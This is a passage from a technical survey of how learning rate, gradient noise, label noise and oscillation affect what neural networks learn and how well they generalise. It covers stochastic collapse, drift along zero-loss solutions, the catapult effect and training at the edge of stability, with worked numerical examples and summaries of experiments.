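Shrinkage can also remove entire units. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from weight configurations that SGD can't leave. If every weight into and out of a unit is zero, the gradients on those weights are also zero with most common activation functions, so the weights stay at zero. If two units in a layer have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same updates and stay identical. In both cases the network behaves like a smaller one.

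Noise can draw a nearby network into such a trap. The earlier calculation carries over if v is the distance from the trap, with noise that vanishes inside the trap. Even if the loss pushes the weights away at a rate μ, they typically move closer as long as μ is less than σ²/2. The variance σ² grows with the ratio of learning rate to batch size, so a high learning rate can hold a network at a point that full-batch descent would leave.

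Chen and colleagues analyse how gradient noise affects a two-layer linear network that learns several independent patterns of different strengths. While the network's response to a pattern of strength s is still small, the logarithm of the response typically changes at a rate of 2s − ηζ², where η is the learning rate and ζ measures the gradient noise. The response to any pattern with s below ηζ²/2 therefore collapses to zero. The weakest patterns in a small dataset are often mostly noise, so leaving them out improves generalisation.

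This gives a reason to stay on the plateau after the loss has stopped falling. Suppose that s = 0.2 and that ηζ² is 1 before the learning rate drops tenfold and 0.1 afterwards. The logarithm of the response falls at a rate of 0.6 before the drop and rises at 0.3 after it. The response therefore takes twice as long to recover as it spent falling, and twenty times as many steps, because each step now covers a tenth as much time. A longer plateau delays the recovery further, but the network would eventually learn the weak pattern, so in this model, too, the benefit depends on when training stops.

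Chen and colleagues tested the prediction with two image networks, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. At a learning rate of 0.1, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000. Waiting longer before lowering the rate to 0.01 still improved final accuracy, and the networks had fewer independent units by the time of the drop. Higher learning rates also generally reduced the number of independent units. Changing the batch size had a more complicated effect, which does not fit easily with a theory in which only the ratio of learning rate to batch size should matter.

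*Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) describes the dynamics of collapse as poorly understood, including when collapse happens and which simpler structure results. The effect of collapse on generalisation is also unclear outside special cases. Losing units may even make it harder for a network to learn something new.

*Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this drawback with two ReLU units. Weight decay during a first task makes the units nearly identical, and a second task requires them to separate. Only inputs that switch on one unit but not the other can drive them apart, and the share of such inputs is proportional to the angle between the units. After long training on the first task, SGD almost never samples one. In one example with batches of 16, four SGD runs stayed at a loss of about 0.6 on the second task, while descent on the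 exact expected loss fell below 0.4 from the same weights, so sampling noise was keeping the units together. In simulations, recovery depended mainly on the angle times the batch size divided by the learning rate, so a higher learning rate made recovery less likely.

### Sparse, linear and coarse

A sparse network uses few distinct features for each input. A linear function has flat boundaries, and a coarse one changes slowly as the input changes. A function can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a label depends on whether two particular switches out of 200 are in different positions. No linear function can compute this label, but a sparse network can do it with two ReLU units. A weighted sum of all 200 switches is linear, but a diagonal network needs 200 nonzero weights to represent it. Sparse hidden features also don't imply sparse input features, since a single hidden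 unit can read every pixel of an image.

The difference matters for Li, Wei and Ma's proof, in which the high-rate network learns the flat boundary P before the bent boundary Q. Two units are enough to represent P, one pointing along w* and the other against it. Two units and a constant are enough for Q. The number of features each boundary needs therefore doesn't explain why the network learns P first. About half of the units that read P stay on for any given input throughout the high-rate phase, so the network benefits from the order in which it learns the boundaries without its features becoming sparse.

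## How noise moves a network after it has fitted the training data

On a loss plateau, gradient noise simplifies a network that hasn't yet fitted its training data. Noise can also keep changing a network that already fits every example. A network with more weights than training examples can usually reach zero loss in many ways, and these solutions tend to form connected curves or surfaces. Each of the n examples imposes one equation on the D weights. If the tangent kernel for the training inputs has full rank, this leaves D − n directions in which the weights can move without changing any prediction on the training data.

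In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) work out how noise moves the weights along a set of points that all have zero training loss. (The proof about learning order is from a different paper, by Li, Wei and Ma.) With squared error, ordinary SGD stops at zero loss because every example's gradient is then zero. Li, Wang and Arora's main application therefore uses label noise, in which training adds a new random error of +δ or −δ to the label at every step. The network can't memorise these errors as it could a fixed wrong label, because they change every time and average to zero.

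### Two weights and one example

A simple example is a model with two weights, u and v, that predicts uv when the right answer is 1. Its loss, ½(uv − 1)², is zero everywhere on the curve uv = 1, so (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all fit perfectly. On this curve, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 0 along the curve and u² + v² across it. The loss is therefore flat along the curve and rises on either side, most gently at (1, 1), where the curvature across the curve is 2. That curvature is 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and about 100 at (10, 0.1).

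If ξ is the random error in the label, the model's error is r = uv − 1 − ξ. The identity for diagonal networks applies here with z = ηr, so each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²r². Without label noise, r goes to zero and u² − v² stops shrinking, so training ends near the point where it first reaches the curve. With label noise, r² averages about δ², so u² − v² keeps shrinking, multiplied by about 1 − η²δ² per step. Eventually u² = v², which on this curve means (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

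For example, let η = 0.01 and δ = 1, and suppose the weights (u, v) start at (2, 0.5). If noise pushes the weights off the curve, they return within about a hundred steps. The difference u² − v² takes about 7,000 steps to halve. Apart from small fluctuations, the weights are at about (1.4, 0.7) after 10,000 steps and (1.08, 0.93) after 25,000. At a tenth of the learning rate, the return to the curve takes ten times as many steps, but the drift along it takes a hundred times as many.

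*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) calls this tendency toward u² = v² a law of balance. The tendency depends on the kind of noise. In full-batch descent with noise added directly to the weights' gradients, the weights wander further and further along the curve instead of settling at the balanced point.

### Why random noise causes a steady drift

The label errors average to zero but still push the weights in a consistent direction, because the drift depends on the square of the weights' distance from the curve, and that square is positive on both sides of the curve.

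Let a be that distance and h = u² + v² the curvature across the valley. Near the curve, the loss is about ½ha². Its slope across the valley, ha, pulls the weights back to the floor. Its slope along the valley is ½h′a², where h′ is the rate at which h changes along the curve. This slope always points toward larger h, so descent moves the weights toward smaller h.

The size of a² depends on a balance between the noise and the pull. Each step adds variance η²δ²h to a, while the pull removes a fraction of about 2ηh of the existing variance. The average of a² therefore settles at ηδ²/2. The curvature h cancels because steeper walls increase both the noise and the pull. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, named their paper after this kind of motion, a random walk with a force that keeps pulling it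 back. Putting the average into the slope along the valley gives a movement per step of

−η × ½h′ × ηδ²/2 = −(η²δ²/4)h′

The drift per step scales as η², where η is the learning rate. One factor of η comes from the step size and the other from how far the noise spreads the weights. The drift therefore takes on the order of η^(−2) steps, while fitting the data takes only about η^(−1).

### The general result

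Li, Wang and Arora extend this to any sufficiently smooth loss whose minima form a smooth set, provided the loss curves upward in every direction leading away from that set. They map each nearby point to the endpoint that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps would reach from there. The pull toward the set doesn't change this endpoint, so tracking the endpoint removes the fast motion across the valley and leaves only the slow drift along it. In the two-weight example, u² − v² identifies the endpoint.

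They prove that as η goes to zero, the position after T/η² steps converges to a limiting path on the set of minima. With label noise, this path isn't random:

dY/dt = −(δ²/4) ∇ᵧ tr(∇²L(Y))

Here Y is the position on the set, t is the number of steps times η², and ∇ᵧ is the gradient along the set. The trace, tr, is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which is u² + v² in the example. Much of this literature calls the trace "sharpness", but it differs from the largest eigenvalue, which can rise while the trace falls.

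The covariance of label noise is proportional to the Hessian, so there is no noise in the level directions and the path isn't random. The theorem also covers other kinds of noise. Noise of equal strength in every direction makes the weights diffuse randomly along the set and drift toward a smaller product of the nonzero eigenvalues instead of a smaller sum. If the noise vanishes at zero loss, as it does in ordinary SGD with squared error, the limiting path stays at a single point.

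Blanc and colleagues discovered the effect of label noise, but their analysis follows it for only η^(−1.6) steps. In that time the weights move a distance of order η^0.4, which vanishes as η goes to zero. At η = 0.0001, that is about 2.5 million steps, while the full drift takes on the order of 100 million. Their theorem identifies which zero-loss solutions training leaves, but not where the weights go afterward.

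Their experiments did run long enough to show the two stages. In one, the task was to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error soon fell to zero with or without label noise. Test error stayed high without label noise, but gradually fell to zero with it, long after training error had. In another, a ReLU network first fitted a set of points with a needlessly wiggly curve, which label noise then slowly straightened.

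### Learning rates that aren't tiny

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, prove a related result that doesn't require the learning rate to go to zero. They show that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of

L + (ηδ²/B) R, where R = −(1/2η) Σ log(1 − ηλᵢ/2)

Here B is the batch size and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. At small learning rates, R is about a quarter of the trace, which agrees with the limiting path of Li, Wang and Arora. As the largest eigenvalue approaches the stability threshold 2/η, its logarithmic term dominates the sum, so R mainly penalizes that eigenvalue.

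In the two-weight example, the same calculation gives a drift speed that is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ηh/2). This factor is 2 when ηh = 1 and 10 when ηh = 1.8, so a high learning rate increases the drift speed by more than the usual η² scaling. The proof requires a fixed margin below the threshold, so it doesn't cover training at the edge of stability. It also guarantees only that training passes near a stationary point. Li, Wang and Arora describe the whole path, but only in the limit of small η.

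Damian and colleagues tested whether label noise could move a network from a zero-loss solution with poor test accuracy to a better one. They started ResNet-18 from two sets of weights that fitted all the CIFAR-10 training images. The first came from full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76%. They made the second deliberately bad by training on random labels before the true ones, which gave a test accuracy of 48%. Ordinary SGD would have stayed at either starting point, but they trained both networks using SGD with labels randomly flipped with probability 0.2. The first network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within one percentage point of it. Test accuracy rose as the trace of the Hessian fell, but this correlation doesn't establish that the lower trace caused the improvement.

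### Sparse regression

The clearest proven benefit concerns a linear rule with d possible inputs, of which only κ matter. (This κ is a count, unrelated to the earlier uses of the letter.) Li, Wang and Arora write each weight of the rule as βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ² and train u and v. If every input is +1 or −1, the trace is

4 Σ (uⱼ² + vⱼ²)

Many pairs of uⱼ and vⱼ give the same weight βⱼ. For a weight of 3, the pair uⱼ² = 5 and vⱼ² = 2 adds 7 to the sum, while uⱼ² = 3 and vⱼ² = 0 adds only 3. The smallest possible contribution is |βⱼ|, so minimizing the trace selects the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Standard results on sparse recovery then guarantee the correct rule with high probability from about κ ln d examples.

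This differs slightly from the Lasso result for label noise in the previous section, where a fixed noise level makes the model sparser but leaves some training error. In the limit of small η, the model fits the data exactly and then becomes sparse.

Full-batch gradient descent needs on the order of d examples if it starts in the kernel regime, where the initial weights are so large that the tangent kernel hardly changes. With n examples, its expected test error is then at least 1 − n/d times the error from always predicting zero. For d = 10,000, κ = 10 and n = 1,000, that factor is 90%. By comparison, κ ln d is only 92, though the theorem multiplies this by an unspecified constant. The lower bound holds for every learning-rate schedule, so annealing alone can't help.

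The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of label noise, because full-batch descent from small initial weights can also find sparse solutions. Label noise removes the dependence on the starting point. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) describes a similar escape from the kernel regime, driven by oscillations that label noise causes in the second layer. The theorem of Li, Wang and Arora guarantees that a small enough η and a long enough training time exist for any desired accuracy, but it doesn't give their values, so it can't be used as a training recipe.

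The choice of optimiser changes the penalty. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) proves that Adam with label noise lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries. In the sparse model, this amounts to penalising √|βⱼ| instead of |βⱼ|. Under Adam, weights of 1 and 1 therefore receive a larger penalty than weights of 2 and 0, whereas SGD penalises both pairs equally. So Adam recovered sparse rules from less data than SGD, but it had no advantage in deep matrix factorisation, where the simple solutions have low rank instead of few nonzero weights.

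### How the drift differs from learning order

In Li, Wei and Ma's proof, noise at a high learning rate keeps the network from fitting part of its data, and the benefit comes from what the network learns in the meantime. The drift discussed here starts only after the network has fitted all its training data, and it doesn't need a high rate. In the limit of small η, the learning rate affects how many steps the drift takes but not where the network ends up. Li, Wang and Arora cite experiments in which networks trained at low rates generalise as well as those trained at high rates, given more training time, and present their theory as a study of that case.

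A high rate can still look better when both runs take the same number of steps. How far the weights drift depends on η² times the number of steps, so one step at ten times the rate moves them as far as a hundred steps at the lower rate. A low-rate run with label noise should therefore catch up eventually, whereas under the learning-order account, more training at the low rate needn't help.

The two mechanisms can also occur separately. In the network that Li, Wei and Ma analyse, only the first layer trains. With squared error, the trace at zero loss would then depend only on which units are on for each training input. As long as that pattern stays the same, the trace is constant and the network has no slope to drift down. Blanc and colleagues likewise found no such simplification in ReLU networks with a single trainable layer, either in theory or in experiments.

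The drift is a poor explanation for the crossing curves on CIFAR-10. The high-rate network pulled ahead as soon as its rate dropped, without a long period of training after the fit, and neither network was trained with label noise. The experiment by Das and colleagues on initial weights also suggests that ordinary SGD has too little noise left after fitting the data to cause much drift. They trained networks for 5,000 epochs at a rate of 0.001, or about 2/η² steps, which is the time scale of the drift, yet test accuracy still depended on the scale of the initial weights. Some weak drift is possible, because the classifiers' loss may never reach exactly zero.

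### When less noise means more curvature

Label noise lowers the trace when the network has a single output. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that this is a special case. In their account, SGD at a small learning rate approximately minimises

L + (η/4) × (mean squared length of the batch gradient)

The second part is called the gradient fluctuation. At zero loss, with one output and batches of one example, it equals δ² times the trace, so lowering the fluctuation also lowers the trace. With several outputs, the fluctuation weights each output by the variance of its label noise, while the trace weights them all equally. If some outputs have noisier labels than others, the solution with the least fluctuation is no longer the flattest.

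A two-layer linear network that copies two inputs to two outputs illustrates the conflict. Suppose the label noise has variance 0.0001 on the first output and 1.9999 on the second. The hidden unit that carries the first input also connects to the noisy second output. Even if that connection has a weight of zero, its gradient is the second output's error times the hidden unit's value, so shrinking that value makes the gradient fluctuate less. A larger weight into the first output can compensate for the smaller hidden value, and it adds little fluctuation because that output has almost no noise.

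The fluctuation is smallest when the weight from the first input to its hidden unit is 0.1 and the weight out of that unit is 10. The trace is then about 204, compared with 8 for the flattest solution. *Learning the identity* (2026) tests this case in linear residual networks, with ten runs per setting. The layers' strengths settled near the predicted values, and the remaining differences were smaller at a lower learning rate.

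Xu and colleagues solve the problem for linear networks of any depth. SGD tends toward the flattest solution only if the label noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across outputs. Otherwise, the trace grows at least as fast as the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest noise variances, and can become arbitrarily large. In one experiment, they switched from SGD to full-batch descent while the trace was rising, and the rise stopped. This suggests that gradient noise caused the rise, unlike the rise in sharpness that Cohen and colleagues observed in full-batch training, where there is no gradient noise.

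More unequal noise also produced a larger trace in small ReLU, recurrent and transformer networks. But several of these networks had only 4 hidden units and were trained to match networks with 100, so they may not have had a set of perfect solutions to drift along. The theory covers only small learning rates, and Xu and colleagues say that very large ones might suppress the sharpening again.

This result is compatible with the theorem of Li, Wang and Arora, which allows any noise covariance. The trace falls under the extra assumption that the covariance is proportional to the Hessian, and unequal noise violates only that assumption. More broadly, *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) proves that, for losses with certain symmetries, SGD moves toward a point where the noise in different parts of the network balances, regardless of the starting weights.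 In the example uv = 1, that point happens to be the flattest one.

A solution with a low trace is not necessarily simple. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the link between low trace and simplicity a "folklore intuition".

### Choosing a valley before the fit

The drift keeps the weights in one valley. At a low learning rate η, jumping to another would generally take a number of steps exponential in 1/η. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how a network ends up in a particular valley.

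One experiment trained a fully connected network on MNIST with SGD, using a learning rate of 0.05 and a batch size of 50. At various times, a copy was branched off and trained further with full-batch gradient descent. Without batch noise, each copy should settle in whichever valley SGD occupied when it branched. Copies that branched later reached flatter solutions with lower test loss, up to a point after which the branching time made little difference. Averages over 20 runs showed the same pattern. Flatness was measured as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest eigenvalues, rather than by the trace or the largest eigenvalue.

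Yang and colleagues call that point the freezing time and locate it by comparing which test images the copies misclassify. If two copies each get 200 images wrong and share 150 of those mistakes, they misclassify 250 different images between them, so their similarity is 150/250, or 0.6. After the freezing time, all copies make highly similar mistakes. In most settings, the freezing time came no later than the moment the network first classified every training image correctly, so the network had settled on a solution before it could start drifting along the zero-loss set.

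They repeated the experiment with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500. When η/B was larger, freezing came later (measuring time as η times the number of steps) and the final solutions were flatter. But test accuracy hardly changed, so the experiment gives little evidence about how much this selection helps generalisation.

A model with two valleys offers an explanation. At any fixed point in training, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley because it makes both valleys easier to escape. But this preference grows during training, and stronger noise keeps the weights switching between valleys for longer, so they settle when the flatter valley has a larger advantage. As in the learning-order account, a high initial learning rate therefore plays a role before the network has fitted the training data, though the model contains no patterns for a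 network to learn in any order.

The evidence for jumps between valleys is less direct. Yang and colleagues found loss barriers between the endpoints of separate training runs, but they identified the freezing time from the copies' mistakes, and two copies in different parts of the same valley could also make different mistakes. Flatness also kept increasing during full-batch descent, partly because a ReLU network can shift weight from one layer to another without changing its outputs. Some of the early gain in flatness could therefore come from movement within a valley.

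## What oscillation does when steps are too large to settle

The steps of full-batch gradient descent can be too large for the weights to settle in a valley of the loss, even though there is no noise to move them between valleys. On a quadratic loss with sharpness S, the weights diverge at any learning rate above 2/S. A neural network's sharpness changes as its weights move, so at such a rate the weights often oscillate without diverging. This oscillation affects where training ends up and which examples the network fits.

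### The catapult

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, studied rates that are too high from the first step. Their simplest model has n hidden units without ReLUs, with weights u into the units and v out of them. It has one training example, with input 1 and target 0. The output is f = u·v/√n, the loss is ½f², and the curvature is λ = (|u|² + |v|²)/n. Each step of gradient descent changes f and λ by exact rules:

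f ← (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ ← λ − (ηf²/n)(4 − ηλ)

Here λ is the tangent kernel's value on the training input, which in a wide network is close to the sharpness. It is proportional to the squared length of the weights, so it falls when the weights shrink.

While f is small compared with √n, the terms divided by n hardly matter, so the curvature stays nearly constant and each step multiplies f by about 1 − ηλ. If η is below 2/λ, the output shrinks to zero. If η is between 2/λ and 4/λ, the output flips sign at every step and grows until f² is comparable to n. The second rule then starts to shrink the weights, which lowers the curvature. Once the curvature is low enough for the learning rate, the output shrinks too and training converges. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. If η is above 4/λ, the second rule makes the weights grow instead, and training diverges.

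For example, let n = 1,000 and η = 1.5, with f = 1 and λ = 2 at the start. Training is stable at this learning rate only if the curvature is below about 1.33.

| Step | Loss | Curvature λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 185 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 37 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The loss rises to 370 times its initial value, then falls back below that value by step 11. The curvature ends far below the limit of 1.33, so the network has reached a much flatter minimum than it would have with a low learning rate.

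The growth phase takes on the order of log n steps. Lewkowycz and colleagues found it just as brief in real networks trained with squared error, where the loss initially rose for fewer than ten steps. ReLU networks trained without diverging at learning rates up to about 12/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial curvature, instead of the predicted 4/λ₀. In one full-batch experiment on 512 handwritten digits, test accuracy was highest near that upper limit.

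The benefit was less consistent in larger networks. Comparing networks after an equal number of steps favours high rates, because the weights of a low-rate network have hardly changed by then. Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore also compared networks at equal values of η times the number of steps, and finished every run at the same low rate. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet still did best when its initial rate was above 2/λ₀. A plain convolutional network did equally well at all rates up to the maximum, and its accuracy did not correlate with its curvature.

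After the catapult, the tangent kernel stops changing in the wide model. In the experiment on digits, Lewkowycz and colleagues replaced the network after ten steps with its linear approximation, which has a fixed kernel. The replacement matched the full network's accuracy at rates up to 4/λ₀. So at these rates, a high learning rate appears to affect accuracy by changing the kernel at the start of training. Such an early effect does not fit well with the crossing curves of Li, Wei and Ma, in which the high-rate network stayed behind the low-rate one for 60 epochs, or more than 20,000 steps.

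*Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) extends the analysis of the catapult to the logistic loss, under conditions on how well the classes separate. In its experiments, linear networks generalised best in the catapult phase, even without gradient noise.

### Self-stabilisation at the edge

Training can also become unstable later, because a network's sharpness tends to rise while the learning rate is low enough for stability. Cohen and colleagues call this progressive sharpening. When they trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with almost infinitesimal steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay stable on that path, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and would take at least 16,622 steps to finish. At a rate of 0.16, training soon reached the edge of stability and finished in 329 steps.

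Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why training at the edge doesn't diverge. Let x be the distance from the valley floor along the direction of greatest curvature, and let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Then, approximately,

x ← −(1 + ηy) x

y ← y + η(α − ½βx²)

The number α is the speed at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness's gradient. The two rules produce a cycle with four stages:

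1. The oscillation x is small and the sharpness rises steadily.
2. The sharpness passes 2/η, so y becomes positive and x grows at every step. At η = 0.1 and a sharpness of 21, it grows by 10% a step.
3. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall.
4. The sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks, and the cycle begins again.

The term ½βx² comes from the same geometry as the drift caused by label noise, but here instability, instead of label noise, keeps the weights off the valley floor.

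Meanwhile, descent continues in the other directions. Damian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, including that only one direction is unstable at a time, training stays close to the path of a method that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function and proves that training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

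Lowering the learning rate raises the limit on sharpness. In one run, Cohen and colleagues cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise and continued until it reached the new limit of 300. A high initial rate therefore postpones sharpening, but annealing allows it to resume. In the patch experiment, Li and colleagues cut the rate from 0.1 to 0.004, which would raise the limit from 20 to 500 for plain full-batch gradient descent.

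Over the same number of steps, a lower learning rate can produce a less sharp network. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* reports results for many closely spaced learning rates on CIFAR-10, with 200,000 steps per run and a batch size of 4,096. At the lowest rates, the sharpness fell below its initial value and the loss barely improved. At intermediate rates, a higher rate gave a sharper network. The sharpness fell in proportion to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, only at the edge of stability.

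### The penalty on steep slopes

Finite steps also have an effect when the learning rate is far below the stability threshold. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, compare one step of gradient descent with continuous descent over the same time η. The single step moves the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient. Continuous descent follows the gradient as it changes, which moves the weights by about −ηg + ½η²Hg, where H is the Hessian.

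Continuous descent on a slightly different loss removes this discrepancy:

L + (η/4)|∇L|²

The gradient of the added term is ½ηHg, which over a time η contributes −½η²Hg to the change in the parameters. Discrete steps therefore act approximately like continuous descent with a penalty on steep slopes, and the penalty grows with the learning rate.

In the model that predicts uv when the right answer is 1, the squared slope is 2L(u² + v²). At a given loss, the penalty is smaller when u² + v² is smaller, so a higher rate leads to a more balanced and flatter solution, even without label noise. But the penalty vanishes at zero loss, so it affects the route to the solution and can't move the weights afterwards. Barrett and Dherin also point out that the penalty doesn't help training escape local minima.

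The approximation fails for large steps. On a quadratic with learning rate η and curvature λ, when ηλ = 0.1, the modified loss predicts that each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 0.9003, close to the true factor of 0.9. When ηλ = 2, it predicts a factor of 0.018, but the true factor is −1, so each step lands equally far away on the other side of the minimum. Continuous descent never jumps across a valley like this, so the penalty can't describe the catapult or the edge of stability.

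Barrett and Dherin tested the penalty directly by adding it to the loss of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and test accuracy improved. This is evidence that penalising steep slopes can help generalisation, apart from any other effect of a high learning rate.

### How oscillation can teach a weak feature

When a network converges smoothly, the gradient disappears once one feature has fitted the data, which can stop the network from learning another. Oscillation keeps the gradient from disappearing. *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, by Miao Lu and colleagues, proves that this can be enough for the network to learn a weak feature. In the paper's data, every example contains the weak feature, and most also contain a strong one. The strong feature is a longer vector, so it produces larger gradients.

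One training example with a target of 1 illustrates the argument. The network squares its positive activations, so let the prediction be θ² + φ², where θ measures how much of the strong feature the network has learned and φ how much of the weak one. If ε is the error, 1 − θ² − φ², each step makes the changes

θ ← (1 + ηε) θ

φ ← (1 + sηε) φ

where η is a rescaled learning rate and s is the squared ratio of the weak feature's length to the strong one's. Lu and colleagues used lengths of 0.4 and 2 in their experiment, which gives s = 0.04.

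At a low rate, θ rises smoothly until the error is zero, at which point φ stops growing. Until then, φ grows only in proportion to θˢ. If both start at 0.01, θ increases about a hundredfold, but φ increases by a factor of only 100^0.04, or about 1.2.

At η = 1.2, θ soon alternates between 0.73 and 1.14, as it did in the one-weight model of a loss plateau. The errors alternate between 0.47 and −0.30, so they don't cancel. Because θ returns to the same value every two steps, its two multipliers, 1.56 and 0.64, have a product of 1. Two different positive numbers with a product of 1 always have an average above 1, so the average error must be positive. This makes φ grow by about 0.8% every two steps and double in roughly 180 steps. φ keeps growing until φ² is about 0.17, when θ can settle.

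Lu and colleagues compared learning rates of 1.2 and 0.1 on 16 training examples, two of which lacked the strong feature. Over five runs, test accuracy averaged 99.38% at the high rate and 93.75% at the low rate. One in eight test examples lacked the strong feature, so a network that guessed on those and classified the rest correctly would also average 93.75%.

The theorem assumes that, at every step, the prediction on every example with the strong feature misses its target by at least a fixed amount between 0.2 and 0.8, so it doesn't establish when training will oscillate in this way. Lu and colleagues say the argument would still work if the misses were large only on average. The theorem also requires a learning rate within a range whose upper end is only 1.6 times its lower end.

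This mechanism differs from the one in Li, Wei and Ma's proof, although both improve results on inputs that lack a prominent cue. In their proof, noise delays the learning of the cue, whereas here the network learns the strong feature quickly and the error left by overshooting the target drives it to learn the weak one. The single-example version has no gradient noise, and the benefit appears without a cut in the learning rate.

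### Features that pull in opposite directions

In real images, a strong feature often fits some examples and misleads the network on others. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and picked out the images whose loss changed most at each step. These images tended to fall into pairs of groups that shared a feature, such as planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky. Another pair was cars and trucks with visible wheels and headlights.

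A step that strengthens the link between sky and the label "plane" lowers the loss on images of planes and raises it on images of other objects pictured against sky. The next step does the reverse. Early in training, the network balances the two groups. As the sharpness rises, the balance becomes unstable and the losses swing further at each step, always in opposite directions. The groups are small, so the total loss hardly changes at first, but eventually it spikes. The network then either relies less on the sky or jumps to a different region of the loss landscape.

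Rosenfeld and Risteski checked this account with an artificial, plain sky-coloured image. As they had predicted, the network's class probabilities for this image first settled and later oscillated. They found similar pairs in text, such as a colon followed by "the" and a colon followed by a new line.

"Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization" conjectures that opposing signals cause the edge of stability. The timing of the swings and spikes fits that, but the groups were identified by eye, from the images whose loss was already changing most. Establishing the cause would require changing the groups in the data and checking whether the oscillation changes too.

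### An experiment with two branches

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tested directly whether training at the edge favours some examples over others. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Training used squared error, full-batch descent and a learning rate of 0.01. They tracked four groups of 50 images:

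- **Typical images** lie close to the average image of their class.
- **Boundary images** have an almost even mix of cars and trucks among their 50 nearest neighbours.
- **Atypical images** began as typical ones. Kwag and colleagues shifted each away from the other class by three times the difference between the two class averages.
- **Mislabelled images** are typical images with the wrong label.

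When the sharpness first reached 2/η, which is 200 here, they split the run into two branches. One continued at the same learning rate and stayed at the edge of stability. The other continued at half the rate, which raised its limit to 400 and kept it below the edge until its sharpness reached the new limit. They compared the branches at equal values of η times the number of steps, so the second branch took twice as many steps.

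In the median of five runs, the branch at the edge fitted the atypical and mislabelled images faster, while the branch that left the edge fitted the typical and boundary images faster. A general slowdown in one branch can't explain this, because that branch would then have fitted every group more slowly, as long as ordinary descent was lowering the loss on all of them.

The theory of self-stabilisation suggests a reason. At the edge of stability, training repeatedly pushes the weights toward lower sharpness. This helps a group if lower sharpness also means lower loss on its examples. That benefit is hard to measure routinely, so Kwag and colleagues approximated it with the squared component of the group's gradient along the direction of greatest curvature. This value is large only if the group's gradient is still large and aligned with that direction. When they computed the exact quantity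 as well, the same group led on both measures at 77% of the checkpoints.

They tested alignment by shifting each atypical image as far as before, but in its own random direction. The images were still equally far from their class average, but their gradients no longer reinforced each other. The group's component along the sharpest direction fell by a factor of about ten, and most of the trade-off between groups disappeared. Most of the trade-off therefore depends on the examples being unusual in the same way.

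To test persistence, they replaced squared error with cross-entropy. The atypical images' gradient still pointed in the sharpest direction, but it shrank as the network became confident about them. Only the mislabelled images then had the advantage at the edge, because the network kept predicting their true class and their gradients stayed large.

Natural images followed a similar pattern. At the edge, images farther from their class average tended to have gradients more aligned with the sharpest direction (rank correlation 0.39), while before the edge there was little relation (−0.11).

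Which group of images benefits depends on the data and the network. For cats and dogs, the boundary images were furthest from their class averages, and they gained most. When Kwag and colleagues shifted the atypical images further, those images regained the advantage. In a ResNet, the mislabelled images gained most. The trade-off also appeared with SGD and batches of 128.

The effect weakened with more classes. On small versions of ImageNet photographs with two or three classes, staying at the edge of stability helped only the atypical images. The other three groups, including the mislabelled one, did better after the network left the edge. With five or ten classes, all four groups did better after leaving. These networks had already fitted the atypical images by the time they reached the edge. They also had several competing directions of high curvature, so a single direction no longer described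 the instability well.

### Does a high rate delay memorisation?

High learning rates do not always delay memorisation. On cars and trucks, the network at the edge fitted the wrong labels faster, with both squared error and cross-entropy. The mislabelled images looked typical, so the network had to make exceptions for individual images. This is the same kind of memorisation that a high rate held back in the experiments of Tanaka and colleagues.

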